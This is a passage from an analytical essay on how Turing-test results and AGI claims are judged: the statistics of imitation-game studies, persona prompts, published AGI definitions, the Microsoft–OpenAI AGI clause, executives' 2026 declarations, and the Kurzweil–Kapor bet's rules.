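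This rule treats a failure to find a difference as proof that there is none. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about −0.30 to 0.36. If an undecided verdict counts as half right, judges' true accuracy could be between 35% and 68%. At 68%, the machine's win rate would be about a third, roughly the same as GPT-4.5's without a persona.

Suppose that judges can really identify the machine 65% of the time. If 36 judges take part and all of them decide, at least 25 have to be right for the result to differ significantly from guessing at the usual 5% level. The probability of that is

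P(X ≥ 25) ≈ 0.36,

so the machine would pass nearly two times in three even though people can tell it from a human. The rule also makes passing easier in smaller studies. With five judges, even five correct verdicts would not be significant by the usual two-sided test, and every machine would pass. None of this means that ChatGPT 5.2 failed, and an even split is still the best estimate from these data. But a study that sets out to show equality has to state beforehand how small a difference it will ignore, and then recruit enough judges to rule out a larger one.

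Small samples also weaken reports of failure. Rahimov and colleagues describe a study by Restrepo Echavarría in which judges recognised ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten conversations. Guessing would produce a result at least that good only about 1% of the time, so the judges could probably tell it from a human. But ChatGPT-4's true win rate could be as high as 45%, above the 30% threshold for passing. Giunti (2026) replies to that study in *ChatGPT-4 and Other LLMs in the Turing Test* and separates the criterion for passing, which is a statement about probabilities, from the experimental data, which are only evidence about those probabilities.

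Jones and Bergen recognise the problem and use ELIZA to address it. Judges beat chance against ELIZA, so the experiment could detect a difference. But ELIZA's win rate was far below 50%, so this shows only that the experiment could detect a large one. LLaMa won 45% of its 108 games with undergraduates, which is compatible with a true win rate between about 36% and 55%. GPT-4.5's result does not have this weakness, because judges chose it significantly more than half the time.

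Rahimov and colleagues regard a win rate well above 50% as a sign that something went wrong, since a perfect imitation should win exactly half its games. A win rate of 73% does mean that judges can distinguish the machine from a person, but they usually mistake one for the other, so anyone who knew the win rate could reverse each verdict and be right 73% of the time. But Turing's criterion counts how often the judge is wrong, so it would be strange to fail a machine because judges were wrong too often.

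Jones and Bergen's explanation for the high score is that judges compare each partner with their own idea of how people and machines talk, and a machine can fit that idea better than a person does. The Finnish results support this explanation. Sixteen judges cited colloquial language as a sign of a human, in 23 verdicts. Two of those verdicts were correct and 15 were wrong, because the colloquial partner was usually the model. Judges did better when they looked for a personal history or probed for the known limits of language models.

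Even a large study in which judges did no better than chance would not show that machines write as people do. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, collected answers to questions about short stories and asked judges to pick out the one written by a person, or in some trials the one written by an AI. More than 3,800 people took part. Judges found GPT-5's answers harder to recognise than GPT-4's, but still did better than chance. A simple statistical model based on features such as typos, punctuation and length separated GPT-5's answers from people's with 92.5% accuracy, so the answers differed in ways that most people missed. GPT-5 was also a much better judge than the people were. However, the study tested single written answers rather than conversations, and replacing Turing's human judge with GPT-5 to overturn a pass would change the test after the fact.

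### Does the persona repeat Eugene Goostman's trick?

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, so critics have asked whether the model or the prompt passed the test. The 2024 version of the prompt describes a young, slightly cheeky person who makes spelling mistakes, rarely uses punctuation, knows little and is bad at maths. It also limits most messages to under 30 characters. The persona clearly resembles Eugene Goostman. Rahimov and colleagues object that such personas test a strategy of deception rather than the model's own ability.

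Goostman's persona, however, hid what the program could not do, while GPT-4.5's persona is bad at maths, which hides an ability that many people lack. In the three-party games, judges who recognised a human by what the person did not know were among the most accurate, so a model that can answer everything gives itself away. Turing expected machines to conceal their strengths, as in his sample dialogue, where the machine adds slowly and gets the answer wrong.

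The short messages are harder to defend. A partner who writes very little gives the judge little to examine, which was the point of the parody about the silent typewriter. The five-minute limit leaves the judge with even less.

Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, including ELIZA, whose behaviour comes entirely from rules that a person wrote. Without a prompt, a language model would fail trivially by admitting that it is an AI. A company could also train the prompted behaviour into the model, making the prompt unnecessary. Their reply is good if the system that passed is the model together with its prompt. The paper's title omits the condition "when suitably prompted", which appears in the abstract.

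The plain prompt stated that the models were in a Turing test and had to seem human, but they still lost most of their games. Bergen told UC San Diego that models can appear human but may be less able to work out how. The Finnish study suggests that newer models can work this out. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt. It proposed a Finnish student or working adult between 18 and 35 who chats casually, forgets details and sometimes dodges questions. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human partner's answer. This gave the model an advantage, since a human impostor would not know how long that answer was, and the researchers concede that it may have helped.

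Jones and Bergen's best argument is that a three-party test compares the machine directly with a real person. To win half its games, the machine must seem more human than half the people it meets, and Jones and Bergen say superficial tricks alone cannot achieve this. Some evidence supports that claim. Llama 3.2 1B, instructed to make typos and use slang, won only 29% of its games in the harder test by Rahimov and colleagues. Goostman's persona had not helped it much in direct comparison either.

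Judges can still decide on style when they compare a person and a machine directly. In the three-party games, they tested knowledge or reasoning only 12% of the time, while 61% of games included small talk, and they most often cited linguistic style as the reason for their verdict. A person who writes in careful sentences can lose to a machine that types in lower case, even if the person's answers are better. The human partners had no coaching and earned nothing extra for being convincing. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. GPT-4.5 probably needed the persona to pass, but a weak model could not have passed with the persona alone.

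### Which test is the standard one?

Jones and Bergen say their five-minute experiment is what most people regard as "the standard or original Turing test". The table compares the main experiments with Turing's game.

| Test | Parties | Time limit | Persona | Judges and games | Threshold | Machine taken for human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's 1950 game | Three | None | Machine takes the man's part | Not specified | As often as a man posing as a woman | – |
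| Jones and Bergen, 2024 | Two | 5 minutes | Yes | Prolific, 100 games | Not significantly different from 50%; ELIZA lower | GPT-4: 54% |
| Jones and Bergen, 2026 | Three | 5 minutes | Yes | Undergraduates and Prolific, 254 games | Not significantly below 50%; ELIZA lower | GPT-4.5: 73% |
| Same paper, replication | Three | 15 minutes | Yes | Prolific, 150 games | Same | GPT-5: 59% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | Three | None | A different prompt | 37 games | As often as a man posing as a woman | GPT-4-Turbo: 3% |
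| Rahimov and colleagues, harder test | Three | 5 minutes | Yes | Paid online workers with a bonus, 31 games | None fixed | Llama 3.2 1B: 29% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | Three | None | Written by the model | Finnish volunteers, 36 games | No significant difference from chance | ChatGPT 5.2: 44%, with 8% undecided |

"Standard" is a fair description, since many later writers have taken the test to require three parties, five minutes and lay judges, but "original" is inaccurate. Jones and Bergen write that Turing suggested five minutes as the length of the test, but the figure comes from his prediction about the year 2000. They also used a fixed 50% threshold instead of his comparison with men who pose as women. The time limit makes the test easier for the machine, although the 15-minute replication partly addresses that concern. The 50% threshold, like Shieber's, probably makes it harder.

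Temtsin and colleagues followed Turing's 1950 wording more closely. They allowed unlimited time and ran the man-woman game, but neither choice changed the test after the fact, because both are consistent with that wording. However, their result is for GPT-4-Turbo and does not show that GPT-4.5 or a later model would fail the same test.

Rahimov and colleagues argue that the test should become harder as AI improves. They propose an "Ultimate Turing Test" with experienced judges, expert human partners, speech and video, and tasks such as writing and debugging code. Using it to deny that GPT-4.5 had passed a five-minute three-party test would be changing the criterion after the result. It is a legitimate challenge for later systems, but it is a new milestone and would cause less confusion under a different name.

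## Declaring AGI, 2018 to 2026

AGI has no authoritative text that people can consult when they disagree, as they can consult Turing's paper about the Turing test. Researchers and companies have written several definitions. People who announced AGI sometimes used one of these, sometimes accepted an interviewer's definition, and often gave none.

### Definitions from 1997 to 2025

Mark Gubrud, a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "advanced artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 conference paper that soon became obscure, according to Kahn (2026) in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* In the early 2000s Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently suggested the term to the computer scientist Ben Goertzel. They were working with others on a book about systems that could handle a wide range of problems, when most machine-learning programs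 could handle only one. "General" therefore meant the opposite of "narrow" and did not indicate how well a system had to perform.

Later definitions added a level of performance, and each chose a different one.

| Definition | Task | Human comparison group | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | Operations that would otherwise need human intelligence | The human brain, for complexity and speed | Rivals the brain and is usable in essentially any phase of the work |
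| Goertzel, 2007 | A variety of complex problems, including new ones | None | Solves them, with a "reasonable degree" of self-understanding and self-control |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Most economically valuable work | Humans, not further specified | Outperforms them |
| DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, 2023 | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Mostly skilled adults | Five levels, from "emerging" to "superhuman" |
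| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Ten areas of cognition | A well-educated adult | Matches or exceeds that adult |

None of the five specifies a judge or a deadline. Legg has since offered a shorter version, an agent that can do "the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do", and Kahn asks which things and which people this refers to.

The charter's definition is the one most often held against OpenAI. It requires a system to "outperform" people, not just match them, at "most economically valuable work", which includes nursing, building and cooking as well as desk work. Even reporters who cite the definition change it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, recalls it as doing "all" such work "as well as or better than humans", which includes more work but requires only that the system match people.

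OpenAI has also described AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asks in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) which humans, at what, and with which tools. She also objects to the charter's definition because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. A change in the labour market could therefore make a system count as AGI, or stop counting as AGI, without any change to the system.

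DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues, separates how many kinds of task a system can do from how well it does them. A general system is "emerging" if it matches or slightly outperforms an unskilled person, "competent" if it reaches the median of skilled adults, and "expert" if it reaches their 90th percentile, with two levels above that. In 2023 the researchers rated ChatGPT as emerging and counted no system as competent AGI. Under this scheme, it makes little sense to ask whether AGI has arrived without specifying a level.

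Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and others went further and scored existing systems on ten areas from a well-tested psychological model of human cognition, with each area worth ten points. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. The total can hide a missing ability, because a system with full marks in nine areas and none in the tenth would score 90%. This is a practical concern because GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories.

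### The clause in Microsoft's contract

For seven years, a contract gave legal force to a definition of AGI, or at least to a procedure for deciding whether it had been reached. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, it became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's pre-AGI technology, but not AGI itself. According to reports at the time, OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when AGI had been reached. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from its own decision, since declaring AGI would end Microsoft's rights.

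Microsoft invested a further $10 billion in 2023. According to reporting by The Information in 2024, which Kahn relays, the new agreement defined AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Accountants can check a profit figure much more easily than "most economically valuable work". But profit depends on the market as well as on what the technology can do. A model would earn far less if three competitors sold something equally good, and a narrow product can earn the full amount. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising.

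OpenAI was far from the threshold. It reportedly told investors that it had taken in $13 billion in 2025, had used up $8 billion in cash, and did not expect to break even until 2030. Under the reported wording, however, OpenAI might meet the threshold before earning the profit, because the wording refers to technology that "could generate" it.

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had since started a rival company, tried to use the clause although he was not a party to the agreement. In February 2024 he sued, asking a court to find that GPT-4 was already AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. The complaint cited GPT-4's 90th-percentile score on the bar exam, the figure that Martínez disputed. Most people who declare AGI have something to sell, but Musk had a reason to declare it because doing so would have hurt OpenAI. He withdrew the suit in June 2024, before any court had ruled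 on whether GPT-4 was AGI.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an expert panel, rather than OpenAI, would decide whether AGI had been reached. They dropped the clause in April 2026, before the panel had to give a verdict. After that, OpenAI's executives could say that AGI had arrived without triggering a review or a dispute over revenue, and within five months one of them had more or less said so.

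### Claims from 2023 to early 2026

Microsoft's own researchers had made the first prominent claim. In a March 2023 paper on "sparks" of AGI, they wrote that GPT-4 could "reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of it. The word "incomplete" made this a weaker claim than the paper's title suggested. Critics accused Microsoft of hype anyway, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called GPT-4 "still flawed, still limited". In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford made the claim without that qualification, writing in the magazine Noema that AGI, as early researchers had used the term, was already here.

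OpenAI's o3 renewed the debate in December 2024, when its score on ARC-AGI immediately led some people to ask whether the company had reached AGI. Chollet said it had not, writing on X that o3 still couldn't do a "fair number" of simple tasks, Fortune (2024) reported. His reason implies that a system isn't AGI while people can easily find simple things it cannot do. This criterion is stricter than a pass mark on his own puzzles, but he had never offered the puzzles as proof of AGI.

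Altman's statements in the following year are hard to reconcile. In January 2025, as Kahn recounts, he claimed on his blog that OpenAI had worked out how to create AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". In a Bloomberg interview published that month, he called AGI "a very sloppy term" and said he preferred a scale of five levels, each of which somebody would call AGI. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reported the interview with the claim in its headline that OpenAI's new model "Passes AGI Threshold", apparently referring to the threshold on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which came up in the conversation. Two weeks later, as rumours spread that OpenAI had secretly built AGI, Altman wrote that it had not and told his followers to cut their expectations "100x", as Fortune (2025) reported.

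By the summer of 2025, Altman was calling AGI "not a super-useful term". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years, but was now urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. Fortune (2025) described this as a "vibe shift" toward pragmatism. Late in the year, Altman suggested on the Big Technology podcast that AGI might already have passed unnoticed. Windows Central quoted him as saying of AGI, "We never defined that." OpenAI had defined it in its 2018 charter, and apparently again in a contract, but nobody had turned the charter's definition into a test.

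On 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released o3 to the public, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote on his blog that he thought it was AGI. He dismissed benchmarks and said that he knew AGI when he saw it. A year earlier he had written there that the concept was not especially well defined. A claim of this kind gives no criterion for AGI, so evidence can't confirm or refute it.

The most careful of the declarations appeared in Nature in February 2026. Four scholars at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued that language models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards, including Turing's. They reasoned that a machine should not have to be perfect or competent at everything, since no human is. They required enough breadth and depth of ability compared with people, and they cited GPT-4.5's success in the three-party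 Turing test along with results in mathematics and science.

Their definition is close to the early one but adds a human level of performance, and a reader who accepts it will probably accept the conclusion. Two parts of the evidence are weaker than the rest. GPT-4.5 beat a fixed 50% threshold in five-minute imitation games, which was not quite Turing's criterion, and Turing did not propose his test as a measure of general intelligence. The evidence also came from several different systems, although the claim was about what a single system can do.

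### Jensen Huang and the billion-dollar company

In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, appeared on Lex Fridman's podcast. Fridman defined AGI as an AI that could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion, a definition that almost nobody else uses. He asked whether AGI in this sense might arrive within the next five to 20 years. "I think it's now," Huang replied. "I think we've achieved AGI."

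Huang immediately made the target easier. "You said a billion," he told Fridman, "and you didn't say forever." Fridman's wording allows this reading, under which a company only briefly worth $1 billion would qualify. Later in the conversation, Huang put the chance that 100,000 AI agents could build Nvidia at "zero percent". Kahn takes this as a sign that Huang knew AGI had not arrived. Strictly, the remark doesn't contradict Huang's claim, since Nvidia was worth more than $4 trillion and Fridman had asked only for a $1 billion company.

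As evidence, Huang cited the popularity of agents such as OpenClaw, according to TechSpot, but he did not point to a company that an AI had founded and grown to that size. The claim therefore did not meet even the definition he had accepted, unless "could" means only that he thought it possible.

Fridman's definition is also both too strict and too loose. Hardly anyone could build a billion-dollar company, yet nobody concludes that the rest of us lack general intelligence. A program might also build one with only a narrow talent for, say, trading or making addictive games. Many headlines included "We've achieved AGI" but left the definition to the body of the article, so readers who stopped at the headline would have assumed that Huang meant something much broader.

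### "Welcome to the AGI era"

In spring 2026, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, still spoke of AGI as something to come. He says in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the debate over how far text models could go was settled and that "it is going to go to AGI." Shortly before the release of GPT-6 Astra, Altman called the term "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on the podcast Sources. On 3 September, Brockman ended the press briefing for Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era."

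Brockman's earlier statements varied in strength. He said it was "not unreasonable to feel" that the AGI era had begun. He also said that in a couple of years people might date the creation of AGI to about that time, and that "it might be about this model". TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes a stronger statement: "For me personally, I do think we're there." Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes that reply from The New Stack's report and sums up Brockman's position as "yes-ish".

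Outlets that had heard or read the same remarks passed them on very differently.

| Report | How it put the claim | Brockman's words in the same report |
|---|---|---|
| Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* | Astra "could eventually be seen as" the arrival of AGI | "I think it might be about this model" |
| Forlini | Computer use "could be considered the start" of the AGI era | Calling Astra the first AGI is "reasonable" |
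| Information Age | "OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here" | It is "not unreasonable to feel" so |
| The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) | AGI "has arrived", and Astra "qualifies" | "I do leave it up to the reader"; "I think we're there" |

The last of these was the least direct, since it relayed a Washington Post report. Its headline has a basis, because Brockman's "I think we're there" is a claim. But the headline leaves out three qualifications. Brockman was giving his own opinion, not the company's, he invited readers to reach a different one, and most of his remarks were about an era.

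An "AGI era" is easier to declare than AGI itself because the era could begin first. By some counts, the space age likewise began years before anyone had been to space. Brockman came close to saying this in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded just before the launch. He said that the era had begun "in some ways", and then that the model to cross "most people's AGI threshold" might be the previous one, Astra or the next. If it is the next one, the era will have begun before most people would say AGI had been reached.

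He also explained in that interview why he no longer expected a clear moment. OpenAI had originally imagined a point that everyone would recognise as AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all", because people have their own definitions. That is a reasonable lesson, but it replaces a criterion with a count of opinions. Finding out whether Astra crosses most people's threshold would require a survey, like the Gallup poll that Turing dismissed.

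### Did Astra meet OpenAI's own definitions?

The Next Web placed Brockman's remarks beside the phrase "generally smarter than humans", as if he had been applying it, but he did not apply a definition in any of the quoted remarks. Forlini reports that computer use was what mattered to Brockman. Astra can operate ordinary software through the screen, filling in forms and working through spreadsheets, while earlier agents needed a specially written connection to each program. This is relevant to the charter's phrase "highly autonomous", because a system that can use any program a person can use depends less on people to prepare its work.

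OpenAI's reported scores don't show that Astra meets the rest of the charter's definition of AGI, which requires outperforming people at most of the work they are paid for. The scores include 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of computer use), 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Without a human baseline, they can't show that Astra outperforms people even at the tested tasks. Much paid work is also physical, and Astra has no body. The charter doesn't limit its definition to work done at a computer, so anyone who reads that restriction into it now is reinterpreting it charitably.

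"Generally smarter than humans" is so loose that readers can disagree about whether the same model qualifies. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems that nearly every human would fail completely. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. His prediction is compatible with Astra's score. Walsh also said he would be amazed if Astra had matched *all* human cognitive capabilities, which is more than either of OpenAI's definitions requires.

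In the same article, Johnson does not believe that Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. But without a usable definition, "Astra is not AGI" is as ungrounded as "Astra is AGI". Her premise supports only the weaker conclusion that the question has no answer until somebody picks a definition. She argues more convincingly that a high benchmark score shows strong performance on that benchmark and cannot by itself put a system in a different category of intelligence.

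In *Reacción a "OpenAI’s new Astra model"*, the Spanish AI pioneer Ramón López de Mántaras called the statements a marketing strategy aimed at investors. He added that such programs imitate language so well that people attribute to them a mind they don't have. He may be right about both, but none of the five definitions requires a mind. Goertzel's "self-understanding" comes closest to requiring one.

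### "AGI has arrived"

On Sunday 6 September, three days after the launch, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He credited Astra and promised 400,000 more of Nvidia's processors, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). The chief scientist of OpenAI, which had built Astra, called that same day for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that Huang's post emphasized the 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train Astra, and that the stock market did not react.

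Huang did not define AGI in September, so his claim can't be checked against evidence. If AI had already achieved AGI in March, as he said then, it could not arrive in September, so the two statements are consistent only if he used the term in two senses. In March he was using Fridman's definition, which involved a billion-dollar company, but what he meant in September is unclear. TechSpot thought he sounded both times as if he were trying to sell chips.

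Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". The complaint is hard to answer. By September 2026 several definitions of AGI had been published, one of them with a scoring system. Huang could have cited any of these and shown how Astra did, so that other people could check. Marcus did not need to prove that Astra fell short, because the burden of proof was on the person making the announcement.

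The research firm Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus himself of moving the goalposts. He had helped develop the 2025 definition based on a well-educated adult. When he answered Huang, however, he referred to ten tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence.

Some of this criticism is fair. A well-educated adult could not do most of the ten tasks, so the tasks set a much higher bar than the definition Marcus had signed. But he had published them before Astra existed, so he did not invent them to exclude it. He chose the harder of two standards already on record, which is a milder fault than writing a new one. Under the bet's terms, success at eight of the ten tasks would also be strong evidence that a system has the generality AGI requires, but failure would not be strong evidence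 against it. A system could be as capable as an educated adult and still fail all ten.

Nobody can settle the matter with the published 57% score from the 2025 definition either, because that was GPT-5's result and Astra came out a year later.

### The AGI Society's comparison

A week after the launch, the AGI Society tried to supply the missing comparison by publishing a table of Astra's results beside the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence over the decades. The society represents the research community that Goertzel and Legg's term helped to form. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) starts from the position that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

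The older proposals test different abilities. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot account for. The Coffee Test, attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a robot to walk into a stranger's house and make a cup of coffee. The Robot Student Test requires it to enrol at a university and earn a degree, and the Employment Test, by the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, requires it to do the jobs that people are paid to do. A language model without a robot cannot attempt the Coffee Test. Definitions differ on whether general intelligence includes moving about in the world, and therefore on whether this counts against the model's intelligence. *Levels of AGI*, for example, leaves physical tasks out.

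The Society found evidence for Astra on several of the proposed dimensions, including reasoning, computer use, software engineering and science, but Astra had not been tested on others. The table's entry for Astra on Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test is "Prior GPT evidence", with an asterisk.

That entry is slightly inconsistent with the Society's principle that a result from one system is not necessarily a result for another. The Society raised that principle about the Navier–Stokes proof, which came from an unreleased OpenAI model more capable than Astra. GPT-4.5's success in the three-party Turing test is some evidence that Astra could pass it too, though not proof, because a newer and generally stronger model probably keeps most of its predecessors' abilities. The Navier–Stokes proof doesn't support "Astra is AGI" in the same way, because there is no comparable reason to think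 that a model can do what a stronger one did.

Unfavourable results need the same care. A list of things that GPT-5 could not do does not show that Astra cannot do them. Kahn wrote in March 2026 that models hallucinate facts and struggle with long plans, and hallucination at least is easy to retest on each new release.

### Did AGI arrive years ago?

Musser reports a serious argument from Agüera y Arcas that all the declarations of September 2026 were late. Agüera y Arcas, who still holds the view he and Norvig set out in 2023, argues that how general a system is and how intelligent it is are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they could barely put a sentence together.

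Like a chess engine, a language model trains on one task, which is predicting the next word of a text. The argument is that a model can't do this for a physics lesson, a recipe and a court judgment without learning a great deal about physics, cooking and law. Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader range of abilities. The models of 2023 could do many things they hadn't been directly trained to do. He and Norvig compared them with ENIAC, the 1945 machine that was slow and unreliable but that people still recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

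This reading has the advantage of keeping to the term's original meaning. Legg and Goertzel wanted a name for the opposite of a program that can do only one thing. If they had seen a machine in 2005 that could translate, write code, explain a joke and pass a biology exam, they would hardly have called it "narrow". Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, or to ask whether a machine is conscious or has a soul. In his view, the standard has been raised, and people who say that AGI is still to come are applying the new one. DeepMind's scheme gives him some support, since it classed ChatGPT as the lowest grade of AGI.

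The human case fits poorly with the claim about language. People with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music, so language in humans is one faculty among several. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models are built differently, with no clean division between language and reasoning. The models can also call on other programs for tasks they do poorly.

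A better objection is that users could ask ELIZA anything too, so it isn't enough that the set of things you can ask a model to do "becomes open-ended", as he puts it. Generality also depends on how many of those requests the system can carry out, which means it isn't independent of performance. A general system therefore has to meet some minimum level of performance, and the dispute is over where to set it. The models of 2023 clearly met a low minimum.

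Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, would put the threshold somewhere else. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet or use vast computing power on the simplest query. It would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. As a threshold this is extreme, because it rules out human beings, but the argument behind it is good, and Chollet has made a similar one for years. A system that seems general because it has seen an example of nearly everything may fail where the examples run out, whereas a person who learns quickly from little can cope with what nobody has written about. None of the five definitions mentions how much data or computation learning requires, so Bach is proposing a different criterion, though he does not appear to have tailored it to Astra.

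Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it was useful because it was faster than he was, but that it did nothing he couldn't do himself and lacked a creative spark. The first objection is odd, because a system that can do whatever a leading AI researcher asks of it, and do it faster, would satisfy most definitions of AGI. He more likely meant that he had not yet seen it have an idea he would not have had. His 2007 definition doesn't list creativity.

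That definition includes learning "to solve new problems that they didn't know about at their time of creation". Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 as it played them. If learning within a single session counts, Astra meets this part of the definition, and earlier models also met it to a lesser degree.

If the learning has to last, the answer is less clear. A person who masters a game on Monday is still better at it on Tuesday, but a language model's internal settings do not change with use, and it carries over only what it or its user has written down. Stratechery's interviewer suggested to Brockman that lasting learning was the missing piece, and said that for him AGI had "some connection to learning". Brockman considered it a detail whether memories are stored in the network or in notes outside it, as long as the system adapts to the person using it. He said notes had gone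 "unreasonably far", whereas two years earlier his field had expected to need much longer context, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Goertzel's 2007 definition does not specify which kind of learning counts, and when he wrote it, no machine was good enough at either kind for the difference to matter.

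## Bets and forecasting questions with rules fixed in advance, 2002 to 2026

Jensen Huang could announce that AGI had been achieved without naming a test because nobody could make him name one. People who bet on AI have to agree beforehand on how they will settle the bet, and people who write questions for forecasting websites have to tell forecasters how they will decide the answer. These written rules, called resolution criteria, should make it harder to reinterpret a milestone later, whether to claim that it was reached or to deny it. Some have worked well for two decades, while others became unusable before anyone had settled the question.

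### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

In 2002, Ray Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The stake is $20,000, which goes to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins and to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). The Long Now Foundation, a charity that encourages long-term thinking, administers the bet.

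Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. Each trial has three judges and four candidates: the computer and three people, known as foils, whom the judges must not know personally or by reputation. Each judge exchanges text messages with each candidate for two hours, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews. The candidates may invent their life stories. The computer then has to pass two tests:

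- At least two of the three judges must say that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two foils.

The ranking guards against lenient judges. A judge may call all four candidates human, so a mediocre program could pass the first test with a lenient panel, but it would probably still rank last.

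A committee of three appoints the judges and foils and fills in the details. Kurzweil and Kapor each serve on it or name someone to serve instead, and those two members choose the third. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation picks someone with a "middle ground" position. If either bettor is unavailable at any point in the bet's 27 years, the foundation appoints a person to represent the views in the essay he published with the bet.

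The two men can change a rule only if they both agree, and only if the rule is inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to Turing's intent. "Unfair" could cover a great deal, so the main safeguard is the need for agreement, since a bettor who expects to win has no reason to accept a change that helps his opponent. If either man is unavailable, however, the committee can make the change.

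Kurzweil and Kapor defined "human" and "computer" with great care. A judge may not have a neural implant, and the computer may simulate biological neurons but not contain any. They were less careful about the score. A test session has at least three trials, but the rules don't fix how many of these the computer has to pass. Suppose that a computer imitates people perfectly, so that the judges in effect rank the four candidates at random. Working through the possible rankings shows that its median would be high enough in about 56% of trials. If one success in three trials is enough, its chance of passing the ranking test is

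1 − 0.44³ ≈ 92%,

but if it has to succeed in all three, the chance is

0.56³ ≈ 18%.

The committee could choose either without contradicting the written rules, and the choice could decide the bet.

In 2014, the program Eugene Goostman supposedly passed the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* points out that this was not the test Kapor and Kurzweil had agreed on for their bet. The judges had minutes with each partner instead of two hours, and only a third of them failed to identify the program, whereas the bet requires two-thirds to call it human. The bet's committee had not chosen the judges, and nobody had ranked the candidates.

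Kurzweil declined to claim the win and published a transcript of his own unimpressive conversation with the program. He had graded his own predictions for 2009 much more generously. Having an opponent and a written procedure may have restrained him, though he also thought the program was bad. His complaint that posing as a foreign child restricted the conversation had no basis in the rules, which let every candidate answer with a fictional history.

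GPT-4.5's success in five-minute games does not settle the bet either, because the bet requires a longer test. Kurzweil or another committee member may call a session before 2029 but has to raise the money for it, and the foundation does not have to run more than two before the final one. The lack of a session is therefore not evidence that current models would fail.

Kurzweil's Turing Test bet with Kapor has no winner yet. Around October 2025, forecasters on the site Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85% chance on Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. A few months earlier, traders on the prediction market site Manifold had given him a 60% chance in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, a market that settles only when the Long Now Foundation names a winner.

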